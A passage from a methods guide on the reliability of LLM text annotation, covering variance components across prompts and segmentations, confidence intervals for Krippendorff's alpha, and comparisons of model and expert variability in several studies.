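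|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.12 | Some documents get more positive labels than others under all configurations |
| Document by prompt | 0.04 | A change of prompt affects some documents more than others |
| Document by segmentation | 0.03 | A change of segmentation affects some documents more than others |
| Residual | 0.05 | Run-to-run variability and anything else |

The variance components add up to 0.24, the variance of a yes-or-no label that is positive 40% of the time. Only the first component reflects consistent differences between documents, so the reliability of a single configuration is 0.12/0.24 = 0.50.

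Averaging over several prompts and segmentations shrinks the other components. With $n_p$ prompts, $n_s$ segmentations and one run of each combination, reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_d}{\sigma^2_d + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{dp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ds}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_p n_s}}$$

where the four variances are those in the table, in the same order. For four prompts and two segmentations, the denominator is 0.12 + 0.04/4 + 0.03/2 + 0.05/8 = 0.151, and reliability rises to 0.79. The same components predict the results of other designs:

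| Prompts | Segmentations | Runs of each | Labels per document | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.61 at most |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.79 |

Repeating one configuration helps least, because it reduces only the residual. Even with unlimited runs, reliability could not rise above 0.63.

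Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that for numerical scores alpha estimates the share of variance that comes from differences between texts, so it describes a single configuration, not an average. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues that a study which combines several people's labels should report the reliability of the combined label. The same applies to configurations, but the usual formula for independent raters overestimates their combined reliability because it does not account for the prompts and segmentations they share. For eight configurations with a reliability of 0.50 each, it gives 0.89 instead of 0.79.

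Kishore (2026) shows in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that agreement between repeated runs can overstate reliability. In the artificial data, three models score 120 written requests by learners of English, under four prompts with five runs each. Alpha across the runs of a single configuration is typically 0.93, but the reliability of one configuration is 0.74 once differences between prompts and models count as error. Every run of a configuration uses the same prompt and model, so their peculiarities recur across runs and look like real differences between the texts.

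The formula above measures how consistently configurations rank documents, which suits a study that correlates the labels with another variable. But if one prompt is stricter than another about every document, the ranking stays the same while the share of positive documents changes. A study that reports shares should therefore also count the variance between the prompts' averages and between the segmentations' averages as error. In Kishore's example, including such overall differences between prompts and models lowers the reliability of one configuration from 0.74 to 0.67.

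The researcher must also decide whether the choices tested represent a wider set of possible choices. Prompt variants usually do, since another researcher would write different ones. Segmentation may not, if the study will always average the results from whole documents and from one fixed way of dividing them. In that case, the document-by-segmentation variance that remains after averaging counts as part of what the study measures, and reliability rises from 0.79 to 0.89. The higher figure applies only to those two ways of processing the documents.

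Software for mixed-effects models, such as the R package `lme4`, can estimate the variance components. The standard version treats labels as numbers, so a logistic model is a useful check for yes-or-no labels. In Messing's exam-question study, the logistic version raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 6.1%, but the questions still accounted for most of it.

Variance components estimated in one study are a poor guide to those in another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of models' answers, the model for 41% and repeated runs for 11%. Repeated runs accounted for 34% of the variance in fluency. In Messing's safety test, three models judged whether chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the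 average rating, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%.

### Resampling the documents

All these figures come from a sample of documents, and a different sample would give different ones. A bootstrap estimates how different. For the ten-document example, the procedure is:

1. Make a table with one row per document and one column per configuration.
2. Draw ten rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some documents appear twice and others not at all.
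3. Calculate alpha for the new table.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each document's row must stay whole, because alpha depends on which labels belong to the same document. If the model labelled segments, the row must include the labels for all of that document's segments.

The bootstrap works poorly with few documents. In simulations, Hughes found that the 95% intervals from Krippendorff's own bootstrap contained the true value only 74% of the time, and proposed the row-based procedure, but with the expected disagreement calculated only once. In *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes (2022) then found that this shortcut also made the intervals much too narrow in small samples. Recalculating the expected disagreement for each resample helped, but the intervals were still too narrow because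 duplicated rows make a small sample look more uniform than it is.

Hughes instead recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one document at a time. For the ten documents above, this gives alphas between 0.62 and 0.78. Applying the simple jackknife formula to these alphas gives a standard error of about 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.

The Prompt Stability Score package resamples individual labels instead of whole texts. With 30 runs per text, almost every text appears in every resample, so the confidence intervals hardly reflect the choice of texts and are likely too narrow. Researchers can export the labels and resample the texts separately.

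Resampling documents does not capture the uncertainty from testing only a few prompts and models, and labelling more documents does not reduce it. Suppose the share of documents labelled positive has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across prompts. With 10,000 documents, the standard error from sampling documents is at most half a point, but an estimate from one prompt could easily be 3 points from the average over all prompts.

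Messing found this problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Three models judged the same comparisons under five prompts. Messing checked how often the 95% interval from a single model and prompt contained the average over all 15 combinations. With 2,000 comparisons, it did so only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the interval around the estimate from that one combination.

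### How many prompts, runs and texts

Kishore recommends using six to ten prompt variants and having two experts check that they are equivalent. With only four, the estimated variance between the prompts' averages was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The interval for the variance between the three models was even wider. Segmentation often has only two or three sensible options, which is another reason to treat it as a fixed choice. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses Bayesian estimation, so its reliability estimate reflects the uncertainty in the variance components.

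Advice conflicts on how many times to run each prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends three to five prompts, 20 runs of each and two models for a task with a single label, whereas Kishore's and Messing's results favour adding prompts and models over adding runs. In Messing's safety test, using three prompts and three judges with no repeats cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single configuration. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs of each cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single configuration.

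The disagreement is partly about purpose. A pilot study needs repeats to measure run-to-run variability, and three to five runs are a reasonable start. If this variability is small, the main study can use single runs and spend the money saved on more prompt variants. If the documents are long, the researcher could repeat the runs on only some of them.

The number of texts needed depends on the measure and the desired precision. Megahed and colleagues wanted to estimate agreement across five runs to within 0.10, with 90% confidence over seven models. Using formulas adapted from psychology, they calculated that they needed 216 texts for Gwet's AC1, 847 for percent agreement and 1,317 for the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, another measure corrected for chance. They found no such formula for alpha.

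For alpha, a pilot can supply the estimate instead. The standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of documents. If the rest of the corpus resembled the ten documents above, 100 documents would be enough to estimate alpha to within about 0.11, and 400 to within 0.05. Rare labels require more documents, because alpha then depends on the few that are positive.

A pilot with 100 documents, six prompt variants, two segmentations and three runs would produce 3,600 document labels, which is affordable for short texts. A smaller pilot may be enough to choose a design. Messing reports that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a full study eight times its size.

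### Reliable but wrong

Suppose a codebook counts sarcasm as an attack on another party, but the model interprets every sarcastic remark literally. If a speech's only attacks are sarcastic, the model will label it "no attack" under every prompt, segmentation and run, so the labels will agree perfectly even though they are all wrong.

Megahed and colleagues found something similar in practice. They asked 14 models whether each of 1,350 financial news articles would raise or lower a company's share price the next day. Most models gave the same answer in all five runs for about 90% or more of the articles, but every model did only about as well as chance at predicting how the shares moved relative to the market.

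The task may have been impossible, since markets react quickly to published news. The same answers matched a news service's positive and negative tags 76% to 88% of the time, so they may be a usable measure of an article's tone. But the service generates its tags from keywords in headlines and subtitles, so matching them is weak evidence of that too. Researchers could not tell from the models' consistency whether the answers measured tone, future returns or neither.

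A bias shared by all configurations can even raise reliability. Kishore simulated data in which the models favoured longer answers but the three human raters did not. The average over four prompts and three models still had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average, and the overall averages were almost identical. Because every configuration scored longer answers higher, the analysis treated the effect as a real difference between the texts.

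Kishore detects length bias by subtracting the human score from the model score for each text and testing whether the difference depends on length. An answer about ten words longer than average gained 0.23 points on a six-point scale. Researchers can run the same test for any feature that should not affect the label, such as spelling or the speaker's party, if people have labelled some of the texts.

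## Comparing the model's variability with the experts'

A model's variability can resemble the experts' in three ways. Two configurations of the model may disagree about as often as two experts do, they may disagree on the same texts or labels as the experts, or new instructions may change both the model's and the experts' labels in the same way.

A match on one of these does not guarantee a match on another. Suppose six experts decide whether each of four documents expresses a value, and two models each label the same documents under six prompts. The table shows the number of "yes" labels.

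| Document | Six experts | Model A, six prompts | Model B, six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Pairs of labels that disagree | 30% | 30% | 17% |
| Alpha | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Model A has exactly the same alpha as the experts, but it varies only on the documents they found clear. Model B varies on the documents the experts disagreed about, though less than they do. A researcher who compared only the alphas would wrongly choose Model A.

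The table contains no information about reaction. If the prompt offered "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", model B's labels for documents 3 and 4 might change while the experts' stayed the same. Testing this requires rewording the experts' instructions as well as the prompt, which few studies have done. Kostina and colleagues, for example, measure amount and location separately but not reaction.

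### What to compare with what

Most studies compare one model under several prompts with several experts who share one codebook. Several models under one prompt would be a closer match to the experts. One model under several prompts is more like one expert who labels the same interview several times, with the instructions reworded each time.

A peculiarity of the model affects its labels under every prompt, so comparing prompts does not reveal it, whereas comparing experts reveals the peculiarities of each. A model could therefore look more consistent than the experts even if every text were equally ambiguous to both.

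A fairer comparison varies the same factor for humans and models. The table shows which studies have measured each kind of variation, including *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), in which models identified the main arguments in public comments on a proposed US regulation.

| What changes between labels | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the occasion | One expert (Shvets); six people rescoring images | Seven models, ten runs each (Nakamura and colleagues); three models, ten runs each (Shvets) |
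| The instructions | No measurement in these studies | Seven models, 64 prompts (Nakamura and colleagues); four models, five prompts (Najera and colleagues) |
| The annotator | Three students, plus a few experts on two tasks (Nakamura and colleagues) | 13 models, one prompt (Nakamura and colleagues) |
| Both | Crowd workers, ten versions of the instructions (Li and colleagues) | Four models, five prompts (Najera and colleagues) |

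No one has yet measured how much a person's labels change when the instructions are reworded, though most studies of prompt sensitivity need this baseline. That would mean asking the same people to label the same texts again under the new wording, after a gap long enough for them to forget their earlier answers. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether a model is less consistent across prompts than a person would be.

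### How consistent one person is

Some of the disagreement between experts may be inconsistency that each expert would also show when repeating the same annotations. The study of ambiguous images allows a rough estimate. If its correlations of 0.788 within annotators and 0.673 between them are read as shares of the variance, 67% of the variance was common to all annotators, 12% came from lasting differences between them, and 21% came from people changing their minds. Inconsistency within each person would then account for nearly two thirds of the disagreement between two people. This split is only approximate because the two correlations come from different sets of images.

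The expert who labelled the Sumerian myths is a more extreme case, but only for the labels. Kappa was at most 0.29 for the labels, against 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries between segments. Shvets notes that the expert had designed the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the changes. However, the scheme consisted of seven names, such as "contact", "exchange" and "disruption", with no definitions. A codebook might have made the labels much more consistent.

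The expert's changes also followed a pattern. In two of the three myths, the expert began the same function one step earlier or later than before about twice as often as chance would predict. A line-by-line comparison of the labels counts every line between the two starting points as a disagreement, although the order of events has hardly changed. To compare labels alone, a study should fix the segments first, for humans as well as models.

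These studies are too small to give a general estimate of human consistency, but they show that a single round of expert labels mixes lasting differences between experts with temporary ones. Having each expert relabel even 20 or 30 texts after a few weeks would help separate the two.

### How much models and people vary

Nakamura and colleagues collected enough data to compare several kinds of variation on the same texts. They switched six parts of the prompt on and off, which gave 64 prompts for each task. Seven open models labelled the texts under all of them. The study reports the average Gini impurity for texts on which the three students agreed and for texts on which they split. Combining these averages, and correcting for the number of votes, gives the approximate share of pairs that disagreed:

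| Labels compared | Seven tasks with student alpha above 0.4 | Seven tasks with student alpha below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three students, one codebook | 13% | 25% |
| 13 models, one prompt | 12% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B, 64 prompts | 19% | 21% |
| Each of the other six open models, 64 prompts | 6–10% | 7–16% |

A typical model's annotations vary less across 64 prompts than the students' annotations vary from one another, which alone would suggest that the models are overconfident. On the tasks with higher agreement, this gap almost disappears when disagreement among the students is compared with disagreement among the 13 models. On the other tasks, the models still disagree less than the students do. They may apply a vague codebook more uniformly than people do, or they may share tendencies from similar training data.

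Two features of the study complicate the comparison. Half of the 64 prompts lacked the classification rules, so some of the variation comes from changes to the task, not just its wording. Without those prompts, the figures for single models would probably be lower still. Six commercial models among the 13, such as GPT-5.5, were not in the 64-prompt test.

Najera and colleagues also found more variation between models than within them. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium 1,260 comments on a rule about what food shops must stock to accept SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Each model labelled whether a comment supported the rule and gave the comment's main argument in one or two words. Of the five prompts, one was very short, one used headings, one replaced words with synonyms, one added a role, and one added reasons and examples.

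Under every prompt, the models classified comments as support or opposition with 92% to 97% accuracy, measured against the researchers' own labels for 150 comments. Their lists of arguments differed far more. The Jaccard similarity between two lists averaged 0.13 when the same model produced both under different prompts, and 0.03 when different models produced them.

Both figures are low partly because the measure compares exact wording, so "small store burden" and "small business impact" count as entirely different arguments. A model that tends to reuse its own phrases will therefore look more consistent than it is. When the researchers grouped labels by meaning, the models still often chose different arguments. But most of the pairs from different models also came from different prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that the method cannot precisely separate the effects of model and prompt.

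Their test with a fixed list of 17 arguments, written by nutrition experts, is easier to interpret. Each model labelled every comment ten times. Accuracy on the main argument ranged from 41% for Mistral to 70% for Gemini, while the standard deviation across one model's runs was only 1 to 3 points. Repeating only Mistral's run would have produced steady results without revealing that another model was far more accurate. The researchers did not reword this prompt, and rewording it could have a larger effect.

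The list also raised the share of comments for which all four models chose the same argument, from 1.4% when they could use their own words to 30%. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses differences of interpretation without resolving them, which is a reasonable concern if the aim is to discover what the public said. But a codebook is meant to restrict the answers, so when applying one, the comments worth examining are the 70% on which the models still differed.

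### Whether they vary on the same texts

The 64 prompts provide the best evidence about where the variability occurs. The table gives each model's average Gini impurity across prompts for the seven tasks with higher student agreement.

| Model | Texts on which the students agreed | Texts on which they split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.041 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.053 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.135 |
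| Gemma 3-27B | 0.058 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 |

Six of the seven models were significantly more sensitive to the prompt on texts that divided the students, and the same was true on the tasks with lower agreement. Mistral 7B was the exception in both groups. Its labels changed more than those of most models, but about as often on clear texts as on disputed ones, which is consistent with instability unrelated to the text.

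Even on disputed texts, most prompts produced the same label. An impurity of 0.165 corresponds to about 6 of the 64 prompts disagreeing with the rest, whereas the students had split two to one. A researcher who tried five prompts could easily get five identical labels for a text that experts would disagree about. Variation across prompts is therefore a useful sign of ambiguity, but getting the same label from several prompts is poor evidence that a text is clear.

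The true match may be closer than these figures suggest, because three students are too few to identify every ambiguous text. If one reader in five would label a text differently, three readers will still all agree about half the time, so some of the texts in the "agreed" column are probably ambiguous.

Disagreement between models was a stronger sign of human disagreement. When all 13 models used the same prompt, Gini impurity was 0.075 on texts where the students agreed and 0.250 where they disagreed. The students wrote the study, so Nakamura and colleagues also checked the pattern against labels from the four original coders of a project on nostalgia in party manifestos. Impurity was 0.163 where those coders agreed and 0.304 where they did not. For the sentences from British manifestos, which had six original coders, it rose from 0.276 to 0.364, a difference that could be due to chance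 (p = 0.057).

Running one prompt repeatedly is cheaper than either method, but how well it works depends on the model. The researchers ran each of the seven open models ten times at a temperature of 1 and counted the texts whose label changed at least once.

| Model | Label changed, students agreed | Label changed, students split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13% | 31% |
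| Mistral 7B | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 6% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 2% |

If all 1,400 texts count equally, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label for about 270 of them, and the students had disagreed on about 160 of those. A random selection of 270 texts would have included about 76 that the students disagreed on. But the students disagreed on 395 texts in total, so the repeated runs missed well over half of them. With Gemma 3-27B, the runs would have missed nearly all of them. Before a project relies on repeated runs of a given model, a pilot can show whether they help identify texts that annotators disagree on.

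The expert who labelled the Sumerian myths did not concentrate changes of label in particular passages. All three of the expert's readings differed from one another on somewhat fewer lines than they would have if the same number of changes had fallen at random. With only three readings, Shvets could have missed some concentration. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every change of label points to a difficult passage, since a person's labelling can also shift across the whole text.

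### Whether they react alike

Li and colleagues changed the instructions in the same ways for models and for people. They tested crowd workers in the United States and five models that are now old, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B. The workers rated how offensive comments were or chose the emotion in a short description of an event, using the original instructions or one of nine altered versions. Ten workers labelled each text under each version, while each model labelled it 100 times.

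Li and colleagues compared the spread of labels under each altered version with the spread under the original, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.32 for the workers and 0.22 for the models. Two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers even if their instructions are the same, and the researchers attribute much of the workers' divergence to this small group size. The workers' higher average therefore does not mean that they were more sensitive to wording.

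A trivial change gives an idea of how large this background noise was. Altering a conjunction in the list of labels produced a divergence of 0.31 to 0.32 among the workers and at most 0.10 in any model. The other changes should be read against those levels:

| Change | Workers | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, offensiveness | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Reversed label order, offensiveness | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 |
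| Typo in a label, offensiveness | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 |
| Conjunction, emotion | 0.32 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Typo in a label, emotion | 0.34 | 0.14–0.35 |
| Different wording of the labels, emotion | 0.44 | 0.35–0.48 |

Changing the labels themselves shifted the answers of both models and workers. Reversing the order of the labels or misspelling one changed the models' answers well above their background level of variation, but hardly affected the workers' answers. The researchers conclude that typos and label order affect people less than they affect models.

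The study's own significance tests make this less clear-cut. The workers' answers differed significantly after the label order was reversed in the offensiveness task and after a typo in the emotion task. But with 18 such tests, about one should be significant by chance. The tests also treated all answers as independent, although each worker labelled 20 texts, so a few unusually strict workers in one group could have produced a difference. The two clearest results, both significant at the 0.1% level, came from changing the set of labels, which changes the task and should affect any attentive reader.

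The models' reactions also varied more from one change to another, with a standard deviation of 0.14 against 0.03 for the workers. Some of this difference comes from the design, because the researchers chose six of the nine altered versions for having affected the models a lot, moderately or very little. That made a wide spread in the models' reactions almost certain.

The pattern reversed for one change, telling annotators to be careful, which significantly shifted the workers' choice of emotions but barely affected the models. If this is more than chance, people and models differ in which wordings affect them as well as how much, so varying a model's prompt cannot show which wordings would matter to people.

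Each worker saw only one version of the instructions per task, so the study compares groups and does not show how one person's labels would change with the wording. It also used crowd workers on short texts. Experts who have studied a codebook might react less to its surface wording, but the study did not test this. A project with six experts could test it by giving three of them a reworded codebook, although with so few people only a large effect would be detectable.

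In the study, the models' answers were often closest to the workers' when both had read the same version of the instructions, especially if that version added definitions or changed the number of labels. A model and experts may therefore disagree only because their instructions were worded differently.

### Does ambiguity excuse sensitivity?

If a text supports two readings, the label for each is defensible, and a model that switches between them has not necessarily made a mistake. Nakamura and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not automatically count disagreement with a human label as model error.

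This is a good argument about single labels, but it does not apply to totals. Suppose 20% of 1,000 speeches clearly attack another party, 50% clearly do not, and 30% are borderline. A strict prompt might label none of the borderline speeches as attacks, and a lenient one might label all of them. Every label would be defensible, yet the share of attacks would be 20% with the strict prompt and 50% with the lenient one. Ambiguity explains why the results could differ so much, but the researcher still has to justify or report the choice of prompt.

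An overlap between the texts on which the model's labels change and those on which experts disagree also doesn't explain why each label changed. Changes caused by a busy server or a reversed list fall mostly on borderline texts too. The overlap shows that the same texts are difficult for the model and the experts, but not that the model changed its label for a reason an expert would recognise. A study of reaction is therefore also useful.

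Another objection is that answers from one model are not independent judgements. If six prompts split four to two, one model has processed the text six times, so the votes contain less information than a four-to-two split among six experts who each read the text.

How much less depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. For $n$ annotators whose errors all have the same variance and a correlation of $r$ with one another, the average is as precise as that of

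$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent annotators. With a correlation of 0.5, 64 prompts are worth about two independent annotators, and no number of prompts can be worth more than that. At 0.1, they are worth almost nine. The studies here do not measure this correlation directly, so these values only illustrate the formula.

Using several models should help, but they are not fully independent either. In the political science tasks, replacing a single model's label with the models' majority label raised alpha with the students by 0.07, slightly less than the 0.08 gained by using the students' majority. If the models had been as independent of one another as the students, a majority of up to 13 models should have raised alpha more than a majority of three students. The models probably had fewer quirks to average out, or shared more of them.

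Najera and colleagues offer weak evidence that models can all miss the same reading. One human annotator and the four models labelled 40 public comments independently, then revised their labels after seeing each other's answers. The annotator changed 21 labels, nine of them to labels that no model had proposed in the first round. But this was one person, who might have changed many of those labels on a second reading anyway.

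Using prompt sensitivity to flag texts for expert attention is thus much easier to accept than replacing the votes of several experts with those of several prompts.

### The alternative annotator test

A researcher may not need the model's variability to resemble the experts' at all. If each text needs only one label, it may be enough that the model represents the group at least as well as another expert would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a formal procedure. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

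1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining experts who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the expert left out.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as that expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the expert's rate minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of using a model.
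5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. For example, suppose that on 100 texts the model matches the other experts better than Anna does on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model then does at least as well as Anna on 80% of the texts, and she does at least as well as the model on 85%. With a margin of 0.2, the model's rate has to exceed 65%, and it is significantly higher (p = 0.007). With a margin of 0.1, it has to exceed 75%, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.2). The same labels would therefore count as a win over Anna if she were an expert but not if she were a crowd worker. Anyone who reports the test should state the margin and explain why a loss of that size is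 acceptable.

The test uses one label per text, so its result applies to only one configuration. In the original experiments, with models from 2024, adding four labelled examples to the prompt often reversed the outcome. In one task, experts and models assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. Adding the examples raised the share of experts that Gemini 1.5 Flash beat from 2% to 61% and lowered GPT-4o's share from 55% to 3%, on average over repeated samples of three experts and 100 texts.

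*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every text. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.40, disagreement may rise from 0.60 to 0.66, which lowers alpha to 0.34.

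They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used the best of five prompting techniques, the number rose to 95. Some of those extra passes may be luck, since a model had five chances to pass instead of one. A researcher should therefore choose the prompt on one set of texts and run the test on another.

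Neither procedure measures whether the model shares the experts' uncertainty. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for their test always gives the majority label. Such a model would never vary, and it would pass even if a third of the experts consistently read the texts differently. Omar and colleagues recommend testing separately within each group of annotators if minority readings matter.

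Both tests also become less informative as the experts disagree more. When the remaining experts are split, chance largely determines whether the model or the expert left out agrees with more of them, so the model will seldom outperform the expert by a clear margin. Omar and colleagues advise using their version only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

To make the result apply to more than one configuration, a researcher could run the test separately for each combination of prompt and segmentation and report how many pass. The researcher could also draw the model's label for each text at random from all the planned configurations, so that the test compares the experts with a typical configuration instead of the one that happened to do best.

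## A worked case: six experts, four models and twelve interviews

Kostina and colleagues vary prompt and segmentation together and have separate labels from six experts, a combination few studies have. Researchers can therefore compare how much the models' labels vary with how much the experts' labels vary on the same interviews.

The experts and the models each ranked the three of Schwartz's ten values that a person expressed most strongly in a two-hour interview. The experts started with 58 narrower subvalues and combined them into the ten broad ones. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.389. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, twelve annotators supplied two labels per text, and the agreement between the two labels, measured by kappa, was 0.582. But each label was a single value for a short text, and two models had already agreed on a label for every text.

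The models were Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion), a Qwen3 model and a DeepSeek-R1 model. All four are open models that newer ones have superseded, and Kostina and colleagues ran them in compressed form. They used four prompts:

- a baseline
- a profile-enhanced prompt (PEP)
- a prompt labelled BC + PEP, which adds a further component to PEP
- a bottom-up prompt (BUP), which imitates the experts' procedure with the 58 subvalues.

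Each prompt ran on whole transcripts and on segments of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly five segments per interview. A merging prompt then combined the segment answers into one top three per interview. This made eight configurations, so each model gave 96 answers about the 12 interviews.

### Scoring a top three

When both lists contain three values, F1 is the share that match. Jaccard similarity uses the same count but is lower when only some values match. One match gives 33% on F1 and 20% on Jaccard, and two matches give 67% and 50%.

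Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the formula for rank-biased overlap (RBO), the measure that also counts order, as

$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

where $A_d$ is the share of values that the top $d$ places of both lists have in common. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall further down the list. Kostina and colleagues do not report a value for $p$, but their scores fit the simplest version for short lists, which is the plain average of $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$. First place still matters most in this version, because it counts towards all three shares.

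The table shows each model's average over its 96 answers. The experts' scores are the human ceiling, and the last row shows the expected score for three values drawn at random.

| | F1 | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 56.6 | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| Llama | 52.1 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Experts | 58.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| Random choice | 30 | 20 | 20 |

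Qwen chose the values almost as well as the average expert. Its 56.6% corresponds to 163 of 288 possible matches, compared with an experts' average of about 168.

Kostina and colleagues conclude that the models were worse at ranking the values than at identifying them. The scores also suggest that the order in which the models listed the values carried little or no information. If a model picks three values and lists them in random order, its RBO will average about two thirds of its F1, provided its matches are spread evenly over the experts' ranks. That would be 37.7 for Qwen and 34.7 for Llama, almost exactly what they scored. The experts would have scored 38.8 with random ordering, but they scored 52.0. A researcher could therefore reasonably use the models' choices but ignore their rankings.

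When two values get the same number of expert votes, their order in the reference ranking is arbitrary, which adds some noise to this comparison. Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as an item's identification number, can inflate RBO because it puts tied items in the same order in both lists. For comparisons with a reference ranking, they provide a version of RBO that averages over all possible orders of the tied items.

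DeepSeek scored below random choice on all three measures, so its results probably reflect a technical fault as well as poor judgement. Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B*, a page about a small version of DeepSeek-R1, recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 and warns of endless repetition or incoherent output outside that range. Missing or incomplete answers would lower all three scores. A study should report how many answers were unusable, because such answers are weak evidence of how a model interprets interviews.

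### Prompt and segmentation

The next table gives the average F1 of the four models under each configuration.

| Prompt | Whole interview | Segments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.7 | 47.5 | −0.8 |
| PEP | 49.0 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| BC + PEP | 44.7 | 46.7 | −1.9 |
| BUP | 46.1 | 41.3 | +4.8 |
| Average | 46.6 | 45.3 | +1.3 |

Whole interviews did slightly better than segments on average, but segments did better with the baseline prompt and whole interviews did better with PEP. A researcher who tested segmentation with only one of these prompts would have made the wrong choice for the other.

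These differences are small for a sample of 12 interviews. Each cell covers 48 answers with three values each, so the largest difference, 4.8 points, is about seven matches out of 144. As a rough guide, if a model's two scores for the same interview had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each difference would be nearly 4 points. None of the four differences reaches twice that. The models all read the same 12 interviews, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

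PEP with whole interviews had the highest F1, but it beat the baseline with segments by only about two matches. The baseline with segments had the highest RBO, at 32.6 against 32.3. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either configuration for a new project.

The bottom-up prompt had the lowest Jaccard and RBO scores with both kinds of input, although it was the closest to the experts' own procedure. One possible reason is that 58 subvalues cannot be divided equally among ten values, so a value with more subvalues has more chances to appear unless the prompt or the aggregation rule corrects for this. Another is that making 58 judgements gives a model more opportunities for error, especially if it repeats them for every segment.

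### Were the models more variable than the experts?

Kostina and colleagues conclude that the models' variability across configurations often exceeds the experts', but their reliability figures mostly suggest the opposite. The spread in the table is the median standard deviation per value, across prompts for the models and across people for the experts, with a 95% interval.

| | Alpha | Median spread per value |
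|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.548 | 0.202 (0.133–0.270) |
| Llama | 0.540 | 0.147 (0.089–0.205) |
| Mistral | 0.393 | 0.280 (0.232–0.314) |
| DeepSeek | 0.128 | 0.254 (0.199–0.303) |
| Experts | 0.389 | 0.252 (0.155–0.338) |

Alpha was higher for Qwen and Llama across prompts than it was among the experts. Mistral was about as consistent as the experts, and only DeepSeek was clearly less consistent. The spreads also suggest that Qwen and Llama varied less than the experts, but the experts' interval is so wide that it overlaps those of all four models. Kostina and colleagues themselves describe Qwen and Llama as overconfident because they varied less than the experts, which is hard to reconcile with the general conclusion.

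That conclusion appears to rest on the standard deviations of the accuracy scores. For F1, these were 25 to 27 points for the models and 22.6 for the experts. Kostina and colleagues describe the models' figures as variation across the eight configurations. But the configuration averages in the earlier table differ by less than 8 points and have a standard deviation of 2.3. Averaging over four models could hide changes in opposite directions, but is unlikely to hide changes this large. If each model's averages had a standard deviation of 26 and the models varied independently, the standard deviation of the four-model averages would still be about 13.

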